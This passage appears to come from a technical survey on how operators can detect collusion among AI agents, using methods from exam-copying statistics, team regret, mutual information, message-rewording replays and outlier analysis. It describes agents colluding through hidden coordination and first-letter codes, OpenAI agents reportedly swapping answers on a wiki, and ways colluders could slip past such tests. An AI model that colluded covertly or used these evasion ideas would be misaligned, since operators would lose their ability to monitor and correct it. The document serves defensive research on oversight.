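Exams resemble code review more closely, because two students answer the same questions just as reviewers A and B vote on the same changes. Good students agree on most answers because the answers are right. Agreement on wrong answers is harder to explain, and Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, calculated how much of it to expect. The probability that students j and k give the same answer to a question is

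P(match) = p_j · p_k + (1 − p_j) · (1 − p_k) · Σ w²

Here p_j is the probability that student j gets the question right, estimated from the student's overall score and the difficulty of the question. Each w is the share of wrong answers that go to a particular wrong option. If both students have a 70% chance of being right and there are four equally popular wrong options, they match with probability 0.49 + 0.09 × 0.25, or about 51%. The expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities over all questions.

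In one class of 348 students, two students gave the same answer to 47 of 50 questions, when the expected number under the model was 26. The P value was about 7 in a trillion. Wesolowsky applied the Bonferroni correction, multiplying the P value by the number of pairs searched, 60,378, and the result was still only 4 in 10 million. Without this correction, a cut-off of three standard deviations would flag about 108 of the 79,800 pairs in a class of 400 even if nobody copied.

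Accused students usually say that they studied together. Wesolowsky checked this explanation against the seating plans and found that, in 40 or more classes, all but one of the flagged pairs had sat next to each other. Many students study together but sit apart, so if joint study could produce such similar answers, the program should also have flagged many pairs who sat apart.

An operator can make the same check by comparing agents from different episodes, which could not have communicated. If those agents agree as often as A and B do, the agreement between A and B is not evidence of collusion. The check matters more for AI agents than for students, because two copies of one model have far more in common than two friends who shared their notes.

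Pairs that could not have copied can also be used to measure a test's true false-alarm rate. In *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014) drew 100,000 pairs of students who had taken Colombian national exams in different rooms. They ran several copying tests, each set to flag one honest pair in 1,000, and one test flagged up to 2.6 per 1,000. They then replaced some of one student's answers with the other's and counted how many of these pairs each test caught. Among the tests with an acceptable false-alarm rate, the most powerful treated one student's answers as fixed and calculated how likely the other was to match them. That method suits cases where an agent copies a leader, but Romero and colleagues consider it the wrong choice when two students work out their answers together.

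Romero and colleagues also proved that if the analyst knows the true probability of every answer, no test based on the number of matches has more power than flagging pairs whose number of matches exceeds a threshold. An analyst who also considers which questions matched could gain power, since a match on a rare answer is stronger evidence than a match on a popular one.

Knowing the probabilities does not help when honest students would have given the same answers anyway. As Wesolowsky notes, no statistical test can detect a student who copies a perfect paper in full. Sunbul and Yormaz, in *Effects of Test Level Discrimination and Difficulty on Answer-Copying Indices*, found that two copying tests had more power on harder exams. For the same reason, an operator will learn more from A and B's votes on difficult changes than from their votes on obvious ones.

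These tests compare pairs, but more than two agents may collude. *Question-Score Identity Detection (Q-SID)* (Yan, Li and Biggin, 2024) presents an algorithm that finds groups of colluding students from their scores on each question and estimates its own error rate.

### How often honest agents match

Suppose two agents cannot communicate and must each name one of four options, succeeding only if they name the same one. It is tempting to assume that they would succeed a quarter of the time by chance. That is true only if they choose all four options equally often. In general, two identical agents that choose independently match with a probability equal to the sum of the squared choice probabilities. If a model names one option 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, the baseline is

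0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52

Two honest copies therefore match 52% of the time. Only success beyond this rate is unexplained.

An analyst who used 25% as the baseline for 20 rounds might flag every pair with nine or more matches, expecting to flag 4% of honest pairs but actually flagging 80%. With the correct baseline, a threshold of 15 matches keeps the false-alarm rate at 3% and catches 80% of colluding pairs that match, on average, in four rounds out of five.

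If the agents are different models, the baseline is calculated by multiplying their probabilities of naming each option, then adding the products. Suppose there are four options. One agent names the first 70% of the time, the other names the second 70% of the time, and each names every remaining option 10% of the time. They would match only 16% of the time. A match rate of 25% would therefore look normal against the naive baseline, even though it is well above the 16% expected for this pair.

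Language models have strong shared preferences. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instruction was only to pick an answer, not to match anyone else's, the models matched each other more often than people did. Models from the same family matched more often still. Some of this matching came from superficial cues, such as an option being listed first. An operator could lower the baseline rate of matching among honest agents by shuffling the options separately for each agent.

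To estimate a baseline, the operator can run each agent alone many times with the same prompt. Aharon and colleagues use a formula that counts matches between distinct runs. If m of n runs name an option, that option contributes m(m − 1)/(n(n − 1)). For 100 runs split 70, 10, 10 and 10, the contributions add up to 51.5%. The prompt must stay the same because changing it can shift the baseline considerably. In their experiments, asking models to choose the most culturally relevant option made them match much more often.

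A high baseline match rate reduces the test's power. If a model names one option 95% of the time and splits the rest evenly, honest copies match in 90% of rounds, and 13% of honest pairs match in all 20. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test could not flag even a pair that matched in all 20 rounds, and it would need at least 30 rounds to flag any pair.

Differences in difficulty also raise the baseline, as they did for A and B's votes, even when the operator planted the flaws. Suppose honest reviewers approve 20% of 100 flawed changes. If all the flaws are equally hard to spot, two independent reviewers should both approve about four changes, and they would both approve 12 or more only 0.07% of the time. If instead every reviewer catches the same half of the flaws and misses each of the others 40% of the time, they should both approve about eight, and they would both approve 12 or more about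 9% of the time.

Even when the baseline is correct, a departure from it shows only that something linked the agents' choices. Language models share errors, which can make some tasks hard for all of them at once. In Riedl's experiments, agents also coordinated without communicating.

### Regret in a team with a known best plan

Matching is only one kind of joint success. Agents on a team often have to do different things, and colluders may want the easiest jobs. *Colosseum* covers such cases with tasks that have a known best joint assignment. In one, based on software ticket allocation, each agent takes a single task or none. The team earns points for each task it takes, with more for urgent ones, and loses points when agents take work that does not suit their skills or when two agents take the same task. The agents discuss their plans over several rounds, then each makes one choice.

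Because the score is a formula, the analyst can calculate the best possible result and what would have happened if any agent had chosen differently. This gives several measures:

- Overall regret is the best possible team score minus the actual one.
- An agent's own regret is the most it could have earned, with everyone else's choices held fixed, minus what it did earn.
- Coalition regret is the average of this for the agents suspected of colluding.
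- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus coalition regret.

Suppose two suspects have regrets of 0 and 2, while the other four agents have regrets of 3, 4, 4 and 5. The averages are 1 and 4, so the coalition advantage is 3, which means that the suspects got much closer on average to their best available outcomes than the other four did.

The analyst needs both overall regret and coalition advantage, because each misses a kind of collusion that the other can detect. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some coalitions to improve their own results without lowering the team's. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies succeeded. Overall regret stayed at the honest level, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while coalition regret was low. The researchers told other coalitions to damage the hospital even at their own expense.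 Those that included the supply agent raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 but showed no coalition advantage.

### What a private channel changed

One experiment in *Colosseum* gave agents an opportunity to collude but no reason to. The researchers ran teams built on each of 19 models, first with only a public channel and then with a private channel added for two randomly chosen agents. They didn't change the prompts or hint at collusion. In a third condition, they told the two agents to maximize their combined reward. GPT-5.4 read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

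| Compared with the public channel alone | Private channel, no prompt to collude | Private channel and prompt to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models with any rise in coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by one point or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The rise in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence that most models collude when they can, because the first row counts any rise, however small. If the channel had no effect, random variation would still produce a rise in about half the models, and 11 or more of the 19 would show a rise 32% of the time. The prompted result is much harder to explain by chance, since 15 or more would show a rise only 1% of the time.

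Comparing 11 with 2 is also misleading, because the second row requires a rise of a whole point. The researchers distinguish three kinds of collusion. Direct collusion appears in both messages and actions. In hidden collusion, the agents' choices favor the coalition while their messages look innocent. In attempted collusion, the agents plan to collude, but their choices don't bring it about. The researchers concluded from the counts in the table that unprompted agents were more prone to hidden collusion.

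The significance tests in the appendix point the other way. The researchers compared each model with and without the private channel on the same ten random versions of the task. With the channel, the judge score rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19 and the one-sided P value was 0.25. The channel clearly changed what agents wrote, but the tests detected no effect on their actions. The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion as mainly attempted, which fits the data better.

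Even "attempted" may be too strong. One example of an unprompted private message shows sensible teamwork, with one agent claiming a high-priority task, suggesting another that suits its partner, and proposing that they avoid duplicating work. On one of the judge's three scoring guides, even a score of 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents more room to talk. A control in which the same two agents had an extra public channel would help separate them.

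On 36 of the transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of three human raters about as well as an individual rater did. But models with larger rises in judge score did not tend to have larger rises in coalition advantage, with or without the prompt. Some agents that planned to collude did it badly. Pairs using the model Kimi K2 gained little even when the researchers let them choose first, although better options were available. In other runs, colluders who tried to persuade their teammates ended up claiming the same task as each other.

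GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. It had shown a large unprompted rise in coalition advantage on 10 random versions of the task, so the researchers expanded the test to 50. The average rise was 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30 and a one-sided P value of 0.02. For comparison, pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents told to collude in a separate experiment on the ticket task had an average advantage of 3.8. The researchers call the GPT-4.1 mini result exploratory because they picked the model for its large effect. If the 50 versions include the original 10, the estimate is probably too high.

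The result also shows that the main experiment had little power to detect collusion by any single model. By a standard approximation, a test with ten versions would detect an effect of this relative size about 23% of the time. A test with 50 versions would detect it 66% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 74 versions. Many of the 19 models could therefore have colluded to this degree without being detected.

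### When nobody knows the members or the best plan

The researchers knew which two agents had the private channel, so they needed to test only that pair. A monitor without a suspected pair would have to test all 15 pairs in a team of six, and a Bonferroni correction would raise a P value of 0.02 to about 0.3.

Coalition advantage also assumes that the other agents are a fair comparison. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, rely on a similar assumption and relate their method to the exam-copying tests. They search the models' internal activations, rather than their answers, for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the team. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.92 when all agents had the same role. When roles differed, it scored 0.52, close to guessing, though it also had only one observation of each agent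 instead of three. Two security reviewers may well have more in common with each other than with a designer, even if they don't collude.

Measuring regret also requires a best outcome that someone can calculate. This is feasible when a few agents each choose once from a short list, but a software project has no formula for its best result, and an early decision may affect the outcome weeks later. *Colosseum* allows the analyst to use the results of honest runs in place of the optimum, as the private-channel experiment did. The operator then needs runs of the same task that it is confident were honest, and must collect new ones whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

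## The view that messages should be traced into later choices: mutual information

Researchers who use information theory start from the messages rather than the team's performance. If agents A and B coordinate through messages, A's messages must affect what B does next. Because the log contains both the messages and the actions, a monitor can check whether B's choices depend on A's messages without understanding what the messages mean.

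### Measuring the link

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a message type m and a later action y, the formula is

I = Σ p(m, y) · ln [ p(m, y) / (p(m) · p(y)) ]

where p(m, y) is the share of cases with that message and that action, and the sum covers every combination. The result is in nats; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. It is zero if the two variables are independent.

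Suppose A comments on each change before B votes. Over 40 changes, half of A's comments mention the automated tests.

| | B approves | B asks for more work |
|---|---|---|
| A's comment mentions the tests | 16 | 4 |
| A's comment does not | 4 | 16 |

Two cells hold 40% of the cases each and two hold 10% each, whereas each would hold about a quarter if the comments made no difference. The mutual information is therefore 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25), or 0.193 nats (0.28 bits). To an observer who hasn't seen the comment, B's two possible votes are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the comment removes 28% of that uncertainty.

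The analyst can get a P value by shuffling B's votes, as with the count of agreements, or by multiplying the mutual information by twice the number of cases, which gives a statistic with a known distribution. Here the statistic is 15.4, which gives a P value of about 0.0001. Mutual information also detects patterns that a count of agreements would miss, because it would be just as high if B always did the opposite of what A's comment suggested.

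The link may still have an innocent explanation. B may have found A's comments persuasive, or both agents may be reacting to the test results.

### Turning text into a variable

Real comments rarely repeat word for word, so the analyst has to group them before computing the mutual information. If the analyst treated all 40 as different types, each type would occur with exactly one vote, and the mutual information would reach its maximum of 0.693 nats even if B ignored every comment.

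A common way to group messages is to run each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then sorts the messages into groups. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, note that the mutual information between two continuous variables is the highest value that grouping them can approach, so any particular grouping gives that value or less.

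Sorting messages by meaning can discard all the information that links them to later choices. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) studied a simulated market in which one seller used the first letter of each message to tell a partner what to do. S meant "hold your price" and L meant "lower it". Each remark had an S version and an L version with the same meaning. An analyst who sorted the remarks by meaning would group both versions together and find no link to the partner's prices, even if the partner obeyed every letter. Denamganaï splits the information in a message into a part that survives rewording, which sorting by meaning keeps, and a part that depends on the exact words, which it loses.

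Sorting comments and actions into more groups preserves more of the information but reduces the power of the test. Suppose A's comments carry a binary signal and B follows it 66% of the time, which gives mutual information of 0.05 nats. With 200 episodes and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test that sorts comments and votes into the right two groups would detect the link more than 99% of the time. If the analyst used ten groups of comments and five kinds of action without capturing any more information, the power would fall to about two-thirds.

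Neural estimators avoid grouping. One, MINE, trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs of message and action and low scores to shuffled pairs. The estimate is the average score of the real pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^f over the shuffled pairs. A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and a sample may contain none of them. For this reason, McAllester and Stratos argue that an estimate of this kind from N pairs cannot be a reliable lower bound if it exceeds ln N, which is 5.3 nats for 200 pairs. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate amount of data.

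They suggest training two models instead. One would predict B's action without A's message and the other with it, and the improvement in prediction would be the estimate of mutual information. This estimate can be too high or too low, but in their synthetic experiments it outperformed estimators like MINE. The analyst should score both models on episodes not used in training, because a large network can memorize which message went with which action.

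### Messages that nobody uses

Researchers who train agents to communicate have used mutual information for years to check whether the training worked. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides measures of communication into those that detect signaling, where an agent's messages relate to what it sees or does, and those that detect listening, where messages change what another agent does.

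- Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.
- Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between an agent's message and the other agent's next action.
- Causal influence of communication is calculated by changing the message while keeping the situation fixed, and measuring how the listener's action probabilities respond.

They tested these ideas on a simple game. Two agents each choose an action, and a payoff table gives each agent's reward for every combination. Both agents see the table, which changes at random each round, and they exchange messages before choosing. With two actions and four possible messages, trained agents had a speaker consistency of about 0.20 nats, compared with 0.001 when messages were random, so one agent appeared to be announcing its next move.

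The researchers then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random one before it reached the partner. Speaker consistency stayed at 0.20, although the messages could not have helped the agents that received them. The consistency arose because each agent used one network to choose both its action and its message, so the layers that sorted situations by the best action also shaped the message. When the researchers gave messages a separate network, speaker consistency fell to 0.03.

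The causal measure correctly showed that messages had little effect on the listener in most games. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, it was within 2% of the value it takes when the message has no effect. The messages added little because the listener could already predict the other agent's move from the payoff table.

The same problem could arise with A and B. A's comments will predict A's own votes if A is at all consistent, and they may predict B's votes simply because both agents have read the same code. Both results can occur even if B never read A's comments.

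Instantaneous coordination can also miss a real link. Suppose a comment about the tests means "approve" for changes to the payment system and "ask for more work" for changes to the website. If A comments on equal numbers of each, the pooled table has the same count in every cell and the mutual information is zero, even though B follows every comment. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example where one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always makes its best reply. The best reply depends on the payoff table, so across many random tables the announcement and the reply appear unrelated.

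### Comparing actions directly

An analyst can also leave out the messages and calculate the mutual information between the two agents' actions. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (2022) and found the measure could detect varying levels of collusion. They then extended the method to poker.

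Rock-paper-scissors suits this measure because the best honest strategy is to choose at random, so the moves of honest players who follow it have zero mutual information. If two players secretly make the same move in every round, the mutual information is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. If they do so in half the rounds and choose independently in the rest, it is 0.23 nats. The measure therefore rises with coordination, but much more slowly at first.

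Poker is harder because honest players react to each other's bets, so their actions are linked even when nobody colludes. The analyst then needs to know how strong that link is among honest players. Code review is closer to poker in this respect.

### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers evidence on how large the link between agents can become when they cannot send messages. In the study, groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

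If all ten agents make the same guess, the total is always a multiple of ten, so they cannot hit a target of 123. They also tend to overshoot together and then undershoot together. To win reliably, the agents have to behave differently, for example by some making large adjustments while others keep their guesses the same.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

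The analysis uses time-delayed mutual information, which measures how much the agents' current behavior reveals about their behavior one round later. Riedl first classified each guess as high or low relative to an equal share of the target. He then looked for synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses provide together but not separately. Suppose two agents each flip a coin, and a third agent approves a change if the coins match and rejects it otherwise. Predicting the third agent's decision better than chance requires seeing both coins.

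One of Riedl's measures takes two agents and calculates how much of the information about their next pair of guesses comes only from knowing both current guesses. Another looks at the whole group:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

Here V is the group's error (the total minus the target), and X_k is agent k's guess. S is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do in total. It can be negative even when synergy exists, because the formula subtracts information more than once when agents share it. Riedl also measured how well sets of three agents predict the group's next error.

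### What the two shuffles break

Riedl shuffled the data in two ways to find out how large these measures would be by chance. We can think of the data as a table with one row per round and one column per agent.

The row shuffle reassigns each round's guesses among the agents at random. Every round keeps the same total, so the sequence of "too high" and "too low" doesn't change. But guesses are no longer linked to the agents who made them, so if agent 3 usually guesses high and agent 7 usually compensates, the shuffle removes that pattern.

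Riedl describes the column shuffle, which rearranges the data in time, in two ways that test different things. In the main text, it shifts each agent's column separately, which keeps each agent's own pattern over time but breaks the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together, which breaks only the longer sequence. A significant result against the appendix version shows that the order of the blocks mattered, but not that the agents were linked to each other, because the shuffled data keep every link within a round. A monitor looking for collusion would want the main-text version.

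### Results by condition

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| P value for synergy in the whole group | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| P value for three agents predicting the group's next error | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The P values in the table pool all 200 groups in a condition. The last row shows the clearest difference between the conditions. Only the agents told to think about others could jointly predict where the group was heading, and they also took on the most distinct and stable roles. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target, and neither synergy nor shared information predicted success by itself. Riedl found similar evidence of synergy with Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly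 failed to coordinate.

The first row matters most for detecting collusion. Overall, about 32% of groups showed significant synergy between pairs, although no agent could send a message. With a different correction for small samples and a more conservative definition of synergy, the figure was still 20%. A monitor that treated this kind of dependence as a sign of secret communication would wrongly flag between a fifth and a third of these groups.

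The agents all received the same feedback, which depended on everybody's guesses, so each agent could influence the others slightly through the total. Agents in a software team have many such links, including test results, the list of open tasks and the state of the code.

The whole-group measure has the opposite problem. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a P value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined result for all groups was highly significant. This can happen if most groups are slightly above the shuffled level and very few are far above it. Pooling hundreds of groups can answer a question about agents in general, but it does not help an operator who wants to know about one team.

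The choice of honest baseline can reverse the result. When Riedl sorted guesses into three classes instead of two and removed each agent's trend over time, synergy between pairs was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not in the third (P = 0.99). When he instead subtracted the behavior of simulated agents that each halved the range mechanically, only the third condition was significant (P = 0.025). Riedl considers this baseline stricter because it removes whatever agents would do by following the feedback on their own. He could build it because the game has an obvious uncoordinated strategy, which code review lacks.

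In *Critical Mass*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Jenkins proposes extending this decomposition to separate harmless synergy from collusion. That would be very useful, but the decomposition describes how information is spread among agents, not what they use it for, so the method would still have to account for what the operator allows.

### Information from nothing

Estimates of mutual information from a limited sample are too high on average. Even when messages and actions are independent, the counts in a real table never match the expected ones exactly, and the formula treats every mismatch as information. If the table has r rows and c columns and the sample has N cases, the excess is approximately

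(r − 1)(c − 1) / 2N nats

With 10 message types, 5 actions and 200 episodes, this is 9 × 4 / 400, or 0.09 nats. That is almost half the mutual information in the table of A's comments and B's votes, and it would appear even if messages and actions were unrelated. Lowe and colleagues found the same effect with random messages. With six messages, four actions and 1,000 games, the formula predicts 0.0075 nats, and they measured 0.008. With ten messages and eight actions, it predicts 0.032, but they measured only 0.016, so the formula is a rough guide for larger tables.

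A permutation test corrects for this problem because the shuffled data contain the same excess. Comparing raw values is risky, though. In the 10-by-5 example, an honest pair with 100 episodes would score about 0.18 nats, twice as much as an honest pair with 200, so an operator who ranked pairs by raw score would tend to investigate the ones with the least data. Analysts can use the Miller-Madow correction, which subtracts the expected excess, or add half a case to every cell before calculating, and Riedl tried both.

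Sample size also limits how much mutual information one can prove. Suppose that, whatever the true distribution, a method's estimate is no higher than the true mutual information 99% of the time. McAllester and Stratos proved that, with N samples (at least 50), such a method will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of cases. For 200 episodes the limit is 15.6 nats, and proving 50 nats would take about 6 billion episodes.

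The proof relies on the fact that a small sample from a very large set contains almost no repeats. If an analyst has 200 messages and all are different, the messages could have come from a set of a few hundred thousand possible messages or from an unlimited one. The data look the same in both cases, so a cautious method has to assume the smaller set.

This limit does not affect A and B's votes, because the mutual information between a two-outcome vote and anything else is at most 0.693 nats, however long the messages are. The limit matters when both variables can take many values, for example when A writes a design and B writes a program based on it. B's program should depend heavily on A's design even without collusion, so a hidden instruction would add only slightly to a large total. An analyst would need to measure that total very precisely to notice the addition, and the theorem rules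 out even a guarantee that the total is large.

### Shared context

The most serious objection is that A and B see the same things, which could link A's messages to B's actions without any collusion. To rule this out, the analyst has to test whether the messages and actions are independent given the context, meaning everything both agents could see. When the context takes only a few values, such as "tests passed" and "tests failed", the analyst can group the changes by context, test each group separately, and combine the results.

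The context of a code review is the code, which is different every time. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can handle such cases in general. Suppose the context is a continuous variable and a test flags at most 5% of cases in which A and B are independent given that context, whatever the context is and however it affects them. Then the test also flags at most 5% of cases in which they are linked, whatever the link and however much data there is, so it is no better than flagging cases at random.

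A sufficiently complicated context can imitate any link between A's comments and B's votes. Two honest reviewers could have produced almost the same data by both reacting to some fine detail of the code. A test that must never flag such a shared reaction can never flag anything. A permutation test for ordinary independence, by contrast, controls its false-alarm rate without any assumption about how complicated the context is.

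An analyst therefore must assume something about how context affects the agents. Shah and Peters propose to predict each agent's behavior from the context and check whether the prediction errors are correlated, much as Bajari and Ye did with construction bids. The test is valid if the average squared error in predicting A's behavior, multiplied by the average squared error in predicting B's, is roughly well below 1/N. With 10,000 votes, the estimated probability of approval would typically have to be off by less than 0.1 for both reviewers. The requirement becomes stricter as N grows, because in a larger sample smaller prediction mistakes are enough to produce apparent evidence of a link.

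Replacing correlation with mutual information at this step would be a mistake. Suppose two honest bidders are both erratic on complicated jobs and precise on simple ones. Their errors are uncorrelated, but they tend to be large on the same jobs, so their mutual information is positive. A test for any kind of dependence would flag these bidders even if its predictions were perfect.

Shah and Peters mention another exception, which suits AI agents well. Conditional independence is testable if the analyst knows how one of the variables behaves given the context. An operator can estimate this by giving A the same logged prompt a hundred times and counting how often it writes each kind of comment, whereas an economist cannot ask a construction firm to bid on the same job a hundred times. The operator can then replace A's real comments with the fresh ones and check whether B's actual votes fit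 the real comments better than the replacements.

Even if B's votes depend on A's comments and not just on the code under review, the operator still needs to distinguish secret signals from ordinary advice, because honest reviewers listen to each other too.

### Changing the message and rerunning the agent

Researchers who favor this approach reply that the operator can intervene instead of accounting for the context statistically. The operator keeps the context fixed, changes one message and runs the listener again. Any systematic difference in the listener's choices must then come from the message.

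The result depends heavily on what the operator changes. Lowe and colleagues advise against simply withholding the message, because neural networks can behave oddly when an input they expect is missing. A change in B's vote might then reflect confusion. Withholding also removes A's honest advice along with any code, so it changes two things at once, as adding the private channel in *Colosseum* did.

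Denamganaï rewords A's message and also changes who receives it. If the wording contains a code, paraphrasing the message should change what B does, but not what an outsider does in B's place. The outsider is a fresh copy of B's model with the same role and public history, but without B's private instructions and notes.

To measure a listener's reaction, the operator collects several replies to the original message and several to the reworded one. The operator then calculates the total variation distance between the two sets, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's share of the replies. If B holds its price in all five replies to the original, but holds in two and lowers in three after the rewording, the distance is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. The test statistic is B's average distance minus the outsider's.

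Random replies produce some distance even when the message makes no difference. If a listener ignored messages and chose between two actions by coin flip, the average distance would be about 0.25 with five replies to each version. Denamganaï therefore collects a second set of replies to the unchanged message and subtracts the distance between the two sets.

The experiment used a market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by a DeepSeek model, trading over ten hours. Sellers A and B were the suspected pair. A script wrote A's messages. For each condition, Denamganaï ran ten markets and replayed 40 of B's decisions.

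| Condition | Partner's reaction minus outsider's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, A openly states its plan | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared reward and first-letter code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code, and A's stated plan agrees with it | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code, and A's stated plan contradicts it | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

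The gap was large whenever there was a code and close to zero otherwise. In an earlier comparison, rewording changed B's behavior by 0.62 and the outsider's by 0.00. When A openly stated its plan, the outsider's prices responded slightly to what A said, so the outsider was not simply ignoring A.

Reading the messages worked much worse. A language model that saw only A's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. When it saw every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets with no collusion but only six of the ten with the plain code. The false alarms occurred because honest sellers openly discussed minimum prices.

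### What paired runs make possible

Replays avoid the problem that Shah and Peters identified because B and the outsider face exactly the same situation with both versions of the message, so the operator doesn't have to model how the code or the market affects them. Replays also reduce the need for long histories. If A and B have worked together only 20 times, a passive test has 20 observations, but the operator can replay each decision as often as the budget allows. Denamganaï needed 1,840 replies per condition, including those used for checks. More replays make the result for each decision more precise but don't add new decisions, so a code that A used only once or twice would still be hard to find.

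These results do not yet establish the test's false-alarm rate or power. Each row of the table pools ten markets into one result, leaving only three conditions with a code and three without. Even a test that wrongly flagged 20% of cases without a code would flag none of the three about half the time. A single market offers only nine usable decisions. If they varied as much as the pooled decisions did, the interval around 0.59 would be about twice as wide but would still exclude zero.

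The code was also an easy case for the test, because Denamganaï told the agents to use it and rewording nearly always changed the first letter. If both agents had instead learned a convention in training, the outsider might have learned it too, since it is a copy of the same model, and the gap would shrink. The test changes only the latest message, so it would miss an instruction that A gave earlier. Agents that expected such tests could also agree on a way to check that a message was genuine and ignore any that failed.

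Collusion through a shared reward left no gap, because the pair did not need a code. The test also cannot detect codes carried by the choice of topic, which survive rewording, as Motwani and colleagues showed.

For such codes, the operator could replace A's comment with a different one that A might plausibly have written, and again compare B with an outsider. Denamganaï makes such replacements, but only to check that the outsider pays attention to messages. The comparison would be harder to interpret as a test for collusion, because B may have learned from earlier reviews that A's comments about tests are reliable, and so have good reason to give them more weight than an outsider would.

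## The view that collusion will stand out across many episodes: outlier analysis

An operator who replays B's decisions must already suspect that A is sending B signals. Supporters of outlier analysis want a method that needs no suspect and no theory of how the agents collude. They would learn how agents normally behave across many episodes, then investigate any behavior that differs. They argue that nobody can list in advance every channel agents might find, and events in 2026 support them. In June, OpenAI's agents were swapping answers on a dormant German wiki, where few monitors would have thought to look.

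The method works only if collusion is rare in the data and changes something that the analyst measures.

### From logs to a shortlist

The analyst first turns each log into features, which are numbers that describe behavior. Some features describe one agent, such as how often it approves changes. Others describe a pair, such as how often the two agents agree and how soon one votes after the other. Others describe a whole group, such as how many of its messages stay inside the group. An analyst who uses only single-agent features will miss the kind of collusion that Xu and colleagues described, however many episodes there are.

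The next step is to measure how far each case lies from normal. Looking at one feature at a time can mislead, because features move together. For example, pairs that review easy changes agree more often. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure, allows for this. Write z₁ and z₂ for two features, each in standard deviations from the honest average, and ρ for the correlation between them in honest data. The squared distance is

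d² = (z₁² − 2ρ · z₁ · z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the features are a pair's agreement rate and its pass rate, the share of its changes that passed all automated tests, with a correlation of 0.8. A pair with an agreement rate two standard deviations above average and an average pass rate has a d² of 11.1. If its pass rate were also two standard deviations above average, d² would be only 4.4. If honest pairs follow a normal distribution, 0.4% of them have a d² of at least 11.1, and 11% have a d² of at least 4.4.

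Real features rarely follow a normal distribution, so it is safer to set the threshold by scoring honest episodes that the analyst did not use to learn what is typical. The number of honest pairs in these episodes limits how small the P value can be. If a new pair scores higher than all of 99 honest pairs, its P value is 1/100, the lowest possible with that many pairs. To test all 45 pairs in a team of ten with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, using the Bonferroni correction, the analyst needs at least 899 honest pairs.

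Including every feature that might matter reduces the test's power. Suppose collusion shifts one feature by three standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a test of that feature alone would detect 66% of colluding pairs. A distance based on 20 independent features would detect about 16%, because random variation in the other 19 obscures the shift. Without a theory of collusion, an analyst cannot tell which 19 features to drop.

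Finally, a person reads the flagged cases, since a broken tool or an odd task can also make a case unusual. According to Business Today's *OpenAI agent sparks chaos again; Wikimedia flags millions of requests, unauthorised edits*, the Wikimedia Foundation traced millions of automated requests and some unapproved edits to what it believes were OpenAI's agents. Some of the agents had recorded notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but Wikimedia found no evidence that this turned into coordination between agents.

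### Networks of shared actions

Researchers who study coordinated social media accounts often build a co-action network. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that did the same thing, such as posting the same link within a few minutes. Researchers then treat tightly connected groups of accounts as suspected coordination. For AI agents, the shared action could be opening the same file or editing the same page.

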